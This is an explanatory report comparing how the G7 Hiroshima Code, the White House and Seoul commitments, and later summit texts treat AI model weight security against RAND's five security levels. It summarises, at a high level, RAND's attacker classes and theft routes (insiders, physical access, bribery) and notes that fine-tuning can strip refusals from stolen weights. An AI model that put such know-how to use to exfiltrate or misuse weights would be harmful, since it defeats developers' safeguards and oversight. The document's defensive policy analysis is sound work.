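# Model weight security in international voluntary AI commitments: what the pledges say and whether they converge

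## What is model weight security, and what is a graded standard?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Model weight security means the measures that stop people from copying, altering or releasing the weights without permission. A graded standard sets ordered levels of protection and requires higher levels for more dangerous models. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have produced several international texts on the safety of advanced AI that address weight security. Most are voluntary. The best known are the code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in October 2023 (the Hiroshima Code) and the promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (the Seoul Commitments).

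### What weights are and why a copy is worth stealing

A language model predicts what text comes next by turning the text so far into numbers, then multiplying and adding them with other stored numbers called weights. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions are good. The trained weights embody nearly everything the developer has spent on hardware, data and research.

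Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from an American nonprofit research institution, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would cover more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

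The file itself is large but portable. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, and that fits on one ordinary drive of the kind sold for home computers. A connection of one gigabit per second would move it in about four and a half hours. (Developers often keep the size of their models secret, so the trillion is a round number, but RAND also put the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes.)

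The large size of model weights makes them a little easier to protect. Nobody can memorise 2 terabytes, and transferring that much data takes hours, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the theft. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the theft takes 23 days. The network's design, or architecture, is much smaller, and an engineer can memorise it. RAND's researchers concentrated on weights partly because weights are the most valuable thing to steal and among the more practical things to guard.

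To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the hardware to run them and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares weight theft with the theft of know-how, such as a new training method. A stolen weight file can be used at once, without further research. Stolen know-how is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though it may then improve every later model.

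### Why a theft cannot be undone

A company whose model weights are stolen still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. It can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen key, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of the weights. Even if police seize the drive holding that copy, nobody can show that there are no others. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. RAND cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

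Theft also removes most of a model's safeguards. When a customer uses a hosted model, the request goes to servers that the developer controls, where the developer can filter requests and answers, keep logs, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. These controls are not part of the weights, so a stolen copy lacks them. Refusals that the developer has trained into the model are part of the weights and remain in a stolen copy, but whoever holds the weights can remove them with a modest amount of further training, called fine-tuning. RAND judged that abuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

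None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The important decision for these models comes before release, when the developer weighs whether the risks justify keeping the weights closed.

### Insiders and physical access

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or a contractor, steals or leaks weights or helps others do so. Suppose an engineer whose job is to fine-tune a model copies its weights to a drive and sells them. A password system would not stop this, because the engineer has a valid password.

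Physical security protects the buildings, machines and storage devices where a developer holds or uses weights. An undated RAND list of controls for model weights includes badge systems, guards, surveillance and a rule that only authorised staff may enter areas with sensitive data.

Insider threats and physical security overlap in practice, since insiders can usually enter the building. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, and the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. Some staff had raised concerns about security practices since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to sources in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging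 case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

Protecting model weights requires much more than software security. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. One category is unauthorised physical access, from a hidden device to an armed break-in. Another is human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. One tool, a $180 USB cable, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Strong defences in one category do not make up for weak ones in another, since each category can be a separate path to the same file. The experts RAND consulted disagreed a good deal about how feasible the physical and human methods were, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

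### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the scale that most people now use to discuss model weight security. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the final report in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies and others from national security agencies and the security industry.

They first sorted attackers into five classes by resources. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely an operation of each class was to succeed with each of the 38 methods against an average technology company. A method that scored above 1 counted as feasible for that class, and the measures against it went into the matching security level or a lower one. The experts' broader judgment, for instance about how many layers of defence a system needs, then shaped the final lists.

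The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each has a definition in terms of the attacker that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
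| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, makes a weaker claim than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers (most of them, for SL2 and SL4), whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

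RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3. The threat model for SL2 leaves them out, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 groups them with criminal gangs because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The main measures against insiders are to reduce the number of people with access to the weights and to let the rest work only through software that makes copying difficult. A developer's promise to guard against insiders therefore points to SL3 or above on RAND's scale. This level is an interpretation, not part of the promise itself; the Hiroshima Code, for example, predates the final scale.

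The requirements become much stricter at higher levels. RAND's lists include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL2, guards keep unauthorised people out of the data centre. At SL5, even authorised people may enter only under supervision, and the weights sit on a network with no outside connection except where the developer needs them for production use. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

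The experts interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but agreed less as the levels rose. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the measures for SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should be allowed access to the weights. Some put the limit in the low tens, while others said such a large reduction was unnecessary or unworkable.

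The definitions have not changed since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them in the July 2026 study, but relabel the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and add a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks its weights are the more likely target. "SL3" is therefore now slightly ambiguous, though it still refers to weights in most discussion.

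### What the scale leaves open

A graded standard needs ordered levels and a rule for deciding which models belong at each level. RAND supplied only the levels, and its researchers stated explicitly that the scale does not specify how much security a given model requires. Companies have tried to supply the rule in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards, including security. Anthropic and OpenAI issued the first versions of theirs in late 2023, and RAND designed its levels partly to give such policies something concrete to refer to.

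A graded standard matches the security required to the harm a model could do. Requiring SL5 for every model would greatly slow and inconvenience developers to protect models that could do little harm, while requiring only SL2 would leave dangerous models vulnerable to insiders and states. General cybersecurity frameworks have moved toward letting each company define good security for itself, which RAND accepts is suitable for companies whose failures mainly hurt themselves. But companies can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires, and where a failure would hurt the public, outsiders have no common measure by which to judge them. If companies instead follow a fixed list, they may meet every requirement and still neglect their own particular weak points.

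RAND tried to avoid that danger by calling its lists of measures benchmarks, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could therefore claim SL3 because it has put every listed measure in place, or because it believes its different measures would stop the same attackers, and the scale provides no inspector to check the claim. In *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), RAND says its work on weights set a standard that many leading AI companies now use, though this is its own account of its influence. The vocabulary has certainly spread. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal,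 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

### Four kinds of text

How binding a security requirement is depends on the kind of text that contains it. A company pledge, such as the Seoul Commitments, is a public promise by developers. Breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own, though in some countries a consumer protection agency may treat a false public promise as deception. A declaration by states, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, records what governments agree on. It is not a treaty and places no duties on companies.

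A law creates duties backed by penalties, and the main example here is the European Union's AI Act. Providers of general-purpose AI models may sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that don't sign must still meet all of the Act's requirements and demonstrate compliance by other means. Calling the Code "voluntary" is therefore correct but can mislead, because only signing is optional.

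Some texts do not fit a single kind. Governments issued the Hiroshima Code for organisations that develop AI, which can choose whether to follow it. Both states and companies signed the Paris Call of 2026.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Parties | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary AI commitments | US government, with the companies | Seven US companies at first; others joined later | Company pledge, voluntary |
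| From September 2023 | Frontier safety frameworks | Individual AI companies | The issuing company | Company policy, no legal force of its own |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Code | G7 governments | Organisations that develop advanced AI and choose to follow it | Voluntary code |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the first AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration by states, not binding |
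| May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | Companies, with the UK and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first; others joined later | Company pledge, voluntary |
| 2024 | *Securing AI Model Weights* (SL1 to SL5) | RAND | None | Research report, no legal force |
| August 2024 (entry into force) | EU AI Act | European Union | Providers and users of AI within the Act's scope | Binding law |
| February 2025 | HAIP Reporting Framework, a questionnaire on the Hiroshima Code | OECD | Organisations that choose to report | Voluntary reporting |
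| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | European Commission, from a text by independent experts | Providers of general-purpose AI models that sign | Voluntary to sign; helps show compliance with the AI Act |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Its signatories | States and companies | Joint pledge, voluntary |

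## What does the G7 Hiroshima code ask, and where did its wording come from?

In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code), the G7 governments ask developers of the most advanced AI systems to take eleven actions, the sixth of which concerns security. The code is voluntary guidance, and companies, universities, charities and public bodies may endorse it. Much of Action 6 comes from a promise that seven American companies had made to the White House three months earlier. The G7 extended that promise to more kinds of asset and more kinds of attack, but weakened it in several places.

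### Action 6, sentence by sentence

Action 6 has a heading and five sentences, and the strength of the request changes from one to the next.

| Part | What it covers | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards, across the AI lifecycle | "Invest in and implement" |
| Sentence 1 | Weights, algorithms, servers and datasets; operational security; cyber and physical access controls | "may include" |
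| Sentence 2 | An assessment of cybersecurity risks, with policies and solutions to match | "also includes" |
| Sentence 3 | Storing and working with weights in a secure environment with limited access | "should" |
| Sentence 4 | Vulnerability management and regular review of security measures | "includes a commitment to" |
| Sentence 5 | An insider threat detection programme, with limits on access to weights as an example | "further includes" |

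The heading is an instruction, and it is the only place that lists the three kinds of security together. The AI lifecycle runs from design to use, so a developer should protect weights during training as well as after launch.

The first sentence lists weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as things the controls might protect, but only as examples, because the verb is "may include". After the heading, physical security appears only in the phrase "cyber/physical access controls", which is given as an example of how to protect them. Action 6 does not mention guards, locks or the disposal of old drives.

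In the second sentence, the G7 adds a risk assessment, followed by policies and "adequate technical and institutional solutions". It introduces these with "This also includes", which explains what the heading covers and has no "should" or "may" of its own, so the request is presumably as strong as the heading. The goal is cybersecurity "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", and each organisation decides what is appropriate.

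The third sentence matters most here because it is the only one with "should" and the only one wholly about weights. It covers two risks, unsanctioned release and unauthorised access, and either can occur without the other. An employee with permission to use the weights could post them online without sanction, and a hacker could copy them and keep them secret. Because the sentence covers only "unsanctioned" release, developers remain free to publish their own weights. On a literal reading, though, organisations need only have "measures to require" secure storage, and a written rule might count as such a measure even if staff ignored it.

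The fourth sentence includes "a commitment" to run a vulnerability management process, which means finding and fixing known weaknesses, and to review security measures regularly. This wording is odd because the Code is guidance from governments, and an organisation that has not endorsed it has not committed to anything. The G7 set no interval for the reviews and did not define the "high standard" that the measures should meet.

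The last sentence of Action 6 says that an organisation's programme for detecting insider threats should be "robust" and in line with the protection it gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This is the closest Action 6 comes to a measurable standard, but it compares each organisation only with its own practice. A company that guards all its secrets badly can guard its weights just as badly and still be consistent. The comparison also treats weights as an asset that is valuable to their owner, whereas RAND argued for a common measure because of the harm that a theft could do to the public.

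In Action 6, the G7 did not set a security level, describe an attacker that the controls should stop, or state which models need the strongest protection.

### What the G7 took from the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the third, they agreed to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would treat those weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, set up an insider threat detection programme, and keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment.

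The two texts match too closely for coincidence. They share an identical run of 20 words, starting with "establishing a robust insider threat detection program". Action 6 also keeps the pronoun "their" from the White House text, where "their most valuable intellectual property" refers to the companies in the sentence before. In Action 6, "their" has to refer to "Organizations" two sentences earlier, with a sentence about something else in between.

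The G7 code also closely follows the White House text beyond security, in its language on models that copy themselves, on the defensive uses of hacking skills, and on "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws.

The timing also fits. In the July document, the US government promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. On 7 September, G7 ministers agreed the outline of guiding principles that would be the basis for a developers' code, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023). The Code followed in October.

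| Element | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider threat programme | "Robust", and consistent with protection of the most valuable secrets | The same words | Carried over |
| Secure environment for weights | The promise "requires" it | Organisations "should" have measures to require it | Carried over, weaker verb |
| Who may have access | People whose job function requires it | "Limited access" | Weakened |
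| Status of weights | Core intellectual property | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Weights covered | Unreleased weights of models beyond the current frontier | Weights of "advanced AI systems" | Widened |
| Risks to weights | Unsanctioned release | Unsanctioned release and unauthorised access | Widened |
| Physical security | No mention | Heading and first sentence | Added |
| Algorithms, servers, datasets | No mention | Listed as examples | Added |
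| Risk assessment, vulnerability management, regular review | No mention | Second and fourth sentences | Added |

The most significant loss concerns access. In the White House text, limiting access and detecting insider threats were separate duties. In its last sentence, the G7 made limiting access an example of detecting insider threats, which makes little sense because restricting access prevents misuse but does not detect it. The G7 also dropped the test of who needs access. Only the phrase "limited access" remains, in the third sentence, and a company could satisfy it with a list of 20 people or 2,000.

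The G7's version covers more models. The companies' July promises about models applied only to those more powerful than any then released, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one had to exceed. Under a literal reading, the promise to secure weights did not cover GPT-4's, though they were among the most valuable in the world at the time.

Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the threshold changed when they joined, to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. This made the promise relevant to companies well behind the frontier, but it still excluded every model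 a company already had when it signed. The G7's request has no such threshold and covers both old and new models, although it defines "advanced AI systems" as only the most advanced ones, including foundation models and generative AI.

Wang and colleagues, who later scored companies against the White House promises, criticised the promises for not specifying what counts as satisfactory conduct. The same criticism applies to Action 6, which inherited "robust" and "appropriately secure" without defining either. Wang and colleagues also objected that a promise about weights made little sense for some signatories, which largely do not develop models. The G7 partly avoided this problem by addressing developers and asking them to apply the actions "when and as applicable".

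The White House text also differs from the Code in who made the promise. It lists commitments that "companies are making", and each company put its name to them. The G7 governments wrote the Code and called on organisations to follow it. As Wang and colleagues point out, companies have not signed it in the way they signed some national commitments. A reader can therefore check OpenAI's conduct against a promise that OpenAI made in 2023, but before checking a company against the Code, they need to establish whether that company has endorsed it.

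### The shorter version in the Guiding Principles

Principle 6 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, a companion document also from October 2023, has the same heading as Action 6 but only one sentence beneath it, the one with "may include". It omits the secure environment, the vulnerability management process, the regular reviews and the insider threat detection programme. It mentions insider threats only in the heading, and weights only as an example of what an organisation might protect.

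The gap may exist because the two documents have different audiences. The Code is for developers, who hold the weights. The Principles are for organisations that develop or use advanced AI, and the G7 intended them for "all AI actors". Some of these, such as a hospital that uses a hosted model, hold no weights and would have little use for detailed rules about storing them.

The Principles may also explain why Action 6 moves abruptly from "may" to "should". In the Principles, the G7 promised to write a code "based on the guiding principles below". The Code's drafters seem to have kept the Principles' general sentence and added more demanding ones after it, some of them from the White House text. They did not adjust the first sentence to match, and it gained a stray comma ("model weights and, algorithms").

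Comparisons of national policies depend on which document a government means when it says it supports the Hiroshima Process, because support for the Principles alone implies almost nothing specific about weights.

### How much the Code leaves open

Under the Code, organisations should follow all eleven actions "in line with a risk-based approach", meaning that their effort should match the danger. The G7 made this point three times before Action 1. A graded standard also matches protection to risk, but it fixes in advance which risks call for which protections, whereas the Code leaves each organisation to judge its own risks and the protections they call for.

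Suppose two companies train similar models that could help an amateur attack a power grid. One decides to defend its weights against foreign intelligence services, and the other decides that ordinary office security is enough. Both can claim to follow a risk-based approach, and Action 6 provides no way to tell which is right.

Governments have similar freedom, because the preamble allows jurisdictions "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. One G7 member could write Action 6 into law, another could make it a condition of public contracts, and a third could leave it as advice, all without departing from the Code. There are good reasons for this flexibility. The members have different legal systems, and a detailed common rule would have taken far longer to negotiate than the few months between the White House promises and the Code. But it also means that agreement on the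 wording is weak evidence of agreement on what developers must do.

The G7 also presented the Code as a stopgap, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Similarly, companies intended to keep their White House promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Two other actions point toward more precise standards. Under Action 4, organisations should establish or join mechanisms to develop and adopt shared security standards, "where appropriate". Under Action 10, the G7 encourages them to work with standards bodies, including when they write their cybersecurity policies. "Encourage" is weaker than any verb applied to weights in Action 6 except "may". Still, these passages suggest that the governments expected detailed standards to come from elsewhere, and they left organisations free to adopt them. The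 Code would be compatible with a graded scale such as RAND's but does not require one.

### Whether Action 6 has changed since 2023

The G7 called the Code a "living document" and promised to review and update it as necessary, but Action 6 appears to have kept its 2023 wording. The governments have instead revised the HAIP Reporting Framework, the questionnaire in which organisations describe how they follow the Code. In a declaration of 29 May 2026, G7 digital ministers commended the revised questionnaire as a way to make risk assessment and reporting more coherent. At the same meeting, Japan's representative proposed using the revision to attract more participants, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

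A new questionnaire can change what organisations disclose without changing what the G7 asks them to do, so Action 6 still uses the insider-threat standard that seven companies accepted in July 2023.

### What G7 leaders said at Evian

Frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) was a prominent subject at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 to 17 June 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session, the first of its kind, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). Much of the discussion was about access. On 12 June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. The shutdown showed other G7 members how much they depended on American decisions.

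One result was a plan for a US-led "trusted partner" programme, which iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* also covered. Wider access need not weaken weight security, since partners can use a model that stays on the developer's servers. But if the programme involved running models in other countries' data centres, more sites would hold copies of the weights, and the partners would need to agree on how to protect them.

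The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* covers frontier AI briefly. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector. Because frontier models had advanced so quickly, the leaders also wanted the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and work out best practices. They encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies too.

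The statement does not mention model weights, and the request to identify best practices probably does not cover them. The cyber expert group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. It is therefore likely to focus on how banks can withstand attacks that use AI, rather than on how to protect AI companies from theft.

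Elsewhere in the statement, in a passage about supply chains and critical technologies in general, the leaders promised to address "the risk of technology leakage". Stolen weights would clearly count as leaked technology, but the leaders attached no measures for AI companies to this promise. Bitter also quotes an agreement at Evian on "common standards" for assessing AI models, but a developer could meet these while storing its weights carelessly.

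G7 digital ministers discussed the security of frontier models more directly at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. According to 春夏冬, France, as chair, issued a statement that divided the risks into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the second is misuse by malicious actors, for instance in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. "Cybersecurity problems" is broad enough to include the theft of weights, but in 春夏冬's account the ministers did not mention it specifically.

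The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, before and after a model reaches the market. This is close to the language of Action 1. They preferred to coordinate their work through existing channels, including the HAIP Reporting Framework and standards bodies such as ISO/IEC and ETSI. They also considered creating a high-level group on frontier AI but left it as an option.

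## What do the AI summit commitments say, from Bletchley to the 2026 Paris Call?

Governments have held four global AI summits, at Bletchley Park in the UK (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). In September 2026, a group of national leaders issued the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and that November states and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Before Bletchley, the UK asked companies to publish their policies on weight security, and at Seoul companies promised to invest in it. The texts issued after Seoul contain no requests or commitments on weight security.

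| Text | Asks or promises on weights | On insiders | On physical security |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK request and companion paper, October 2023 | Companies to publish their policies | Suggested practices | Suggested practices |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | Companies to invest in protection and explain their safeguards | Safeguards against insider threats | Nothing |
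| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| New Delhi Declaration and company pledges, February 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### What the UK asked companies to publish before Bletchley

In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit. Six of them published policies on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, which appear in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "security controls including securing model weights".

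The UK asked companies only to disclose their policies. It set no minimum level of protection, so a company with weak security could have complied fully by describing it accurately. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) has a heading for each of the nine areas, including the one on weights. The government's page links to policies from seven companies, the original six and Inflection. The same seven had made commitments to the White House in July.

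On 27 October the UK Government also published a longer paper under the same title to help readers judge the companies' policies. It suggested eight kinds of security practice and gave far more detail on insiders than the G7 did in the Hiroshima Code that month. The Government suggested that a company's board should take responsibility for security. The company should screen everyone with access to its assets according to their role, including temporary and contract workers, and watch for security or personal problems throughout their careers. For physical security, it should classify its assets, assess threats such as terrorism and hostile states, and keep a prioritised list of the protections it needs.

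Little of this is specific to weights. The paper lists them among the assets that companies should understand and protect, but its detailed security steps do not cover how many people may copy them or where a company should store them. Companies also did not have to adopt any of the practices. The government called the paper "a potential menu" and said it was not suggesting any particular combination. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the summit, does not mention weights.

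The part of the paper on "responsible capability scaling" had more influence on what came next. Under this process, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, names the safeguards it will need at each threshold, and prepares to pause if they are not in place. It also considers what level of security a model needs during development. As in a graded standard, more dangerous models get more protection. At Seoul, companies promised to follow a version of this approach.

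### The promise to invest in security

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions weights twice, once in the opening passage and once in the eight numbered paragraphs that follow.

In the opening passage, the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices" and list eight. The third is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The eight practices match, in the same order, the eight promises that companies made to the White House ten months earlier. However, the companies kept only the opening line of the White House promise on weights and dropped its specific requirements on insiders, storage and access.

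Almost any spending would satisfy a promise to "invest", and the companies named no result that the safeguards should achieve. The words "best practices" could set a standard, since a company whose security is much worse than its peers' is arguably not following best practice. However, the text does not specify whose practice counts, or whether "current" means in May 2024 or at any later date.

The companies named insider threats but not physical security. The omission is a little surprising because the UK, which co-hosted the summit, had covered physical security in its own paper seven months earlier, and the Hiroshima Code mentions it in a heading. The most likely explanation is that the drafters reused the White House list, which did not mention it.

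The promise covers only "unreleased" weights, so a company can publish a model's weights without breaking the promise. It is less clear whether the promise covers the weights of a model that customers can use but whose weights the developer keeps. It should, because "unreleased" more naturally describes the weights than the model. On that reading, the promise is wider than the original White House version, which covered only models more powerful than any released at the time.

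The Seoul Commitments' definition of frontier AI narrows the promise again, though, because it covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, the promise stops covering a model once newer ones overtake it, even if a thief could still do serious harm with it.

### What the numbered paragraphs add

Paragraph III mentions weights again, as part of a procedure for deciding how much protection a model needs:

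1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models (paragraph I).
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequate safeguards reduced it, and monitors how close its models come (paragraph II).
3. It explains how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within those thresholds. One example is "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" (paragraph III).
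4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold (paragraph IV).

The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit to show how they were meeting the commitments.

Suppose a company sets a threshold that its model must never give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. Refusals and filters may keep the hosted model below that threshold, but someone who stole the weights could get around both, so the weights must also be hard to steal. If the company cannot make them hard enough to steal, paragraph IV commits it "not to develop or deploy" the model at all. Read this way, the numbered paragraphs are much more demanding than the promise to invest, because poor security could stop a project.

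But the strength of the demand depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its government "as appropriate". Weight security is only an example of a safeguard in paragraph III, so a company could write a framework that barely covers it. Companies must assess risks before deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training, even though a thief can copy weights as soon as they exist.

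The UK's 2023 paper was stricter than the Seoul commitments in two respects. It recommended thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one, and it recommended telling the government when that happened. At Seoul, the companies accepted that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had breached a threshold, but they made no specific promise to report a breach.

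Two lines would give signatories a reason to adopt a graded standard for weight security if governments agreed on one. Under the first, companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. Under the second, companies will take "international standards" into account as they improve their safeguards.

### What companies may withhold

In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

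Such an exception makes sense for security, because a public list of the staff who can access the weights, or a plan of the sensors in a data centre, would help a thief. The UK's 2023 paper had already suggested that companies might need to give details of their cybersecurity directly to security agencies.

Each company judges for itself what is too sensitive to publish, so it could publish one sentence about weight security and keep everything else private without clearly breaking its commitment. If two companies publish the same sentence, the public cannot tell which has the better defences.

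Companies commit to even less transparency about their promise to invest in insider safeguards, because it is outside the numbered paragraphs and paragraph VII does not apply to it. Under paragraph VIII, companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their risks and checking whether they follow their frameworks, so a company can comply by stating that no outsider is involved.

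### Who has signed the Seoul Commitments

The UK Government announced 16 signatories in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

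That makes 20, and the total had not changed by December 2025. That month, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Three of the 20 are Chinese, and others are from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. No other text in the summit series contains a promise about weights from such a wide group.

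### Paris and New Delhi

The companies' frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, but the statement that about 60 countries endorsed there is largely about access to AI, work and energy use. The US and the UK did not sign this *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul without repeating or extending them, and did not mention weights, theft, insiders or physical security.

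The New Delhi summit a year later was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its declaration drew more support, with endorsements from 89 countries and the EU (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). The US and China both endorsed it. The declaration has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and trustworthy AI. It describes "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for trust, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that it included no concrete commitments. A government's endorsement therefore doesn't oblige its developers to protect model weights.

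Companies made two pledges at New Delhi, one on sharing data about real-world AI use and one on evaluating models in more languages. Neither concerns weight security. TIME observed that the pledges did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks. The political setting was also unfavourable to common rules. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in Delhi that the US would "totally reject global governance of AI".

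Neither summit withdrew the Seoul Commitments, so the companies' promises of 2024 still stand.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a one-page appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and the list of signatories. The 20 countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but not the US, China, the UK or France. The appeal remained open to other leaders.

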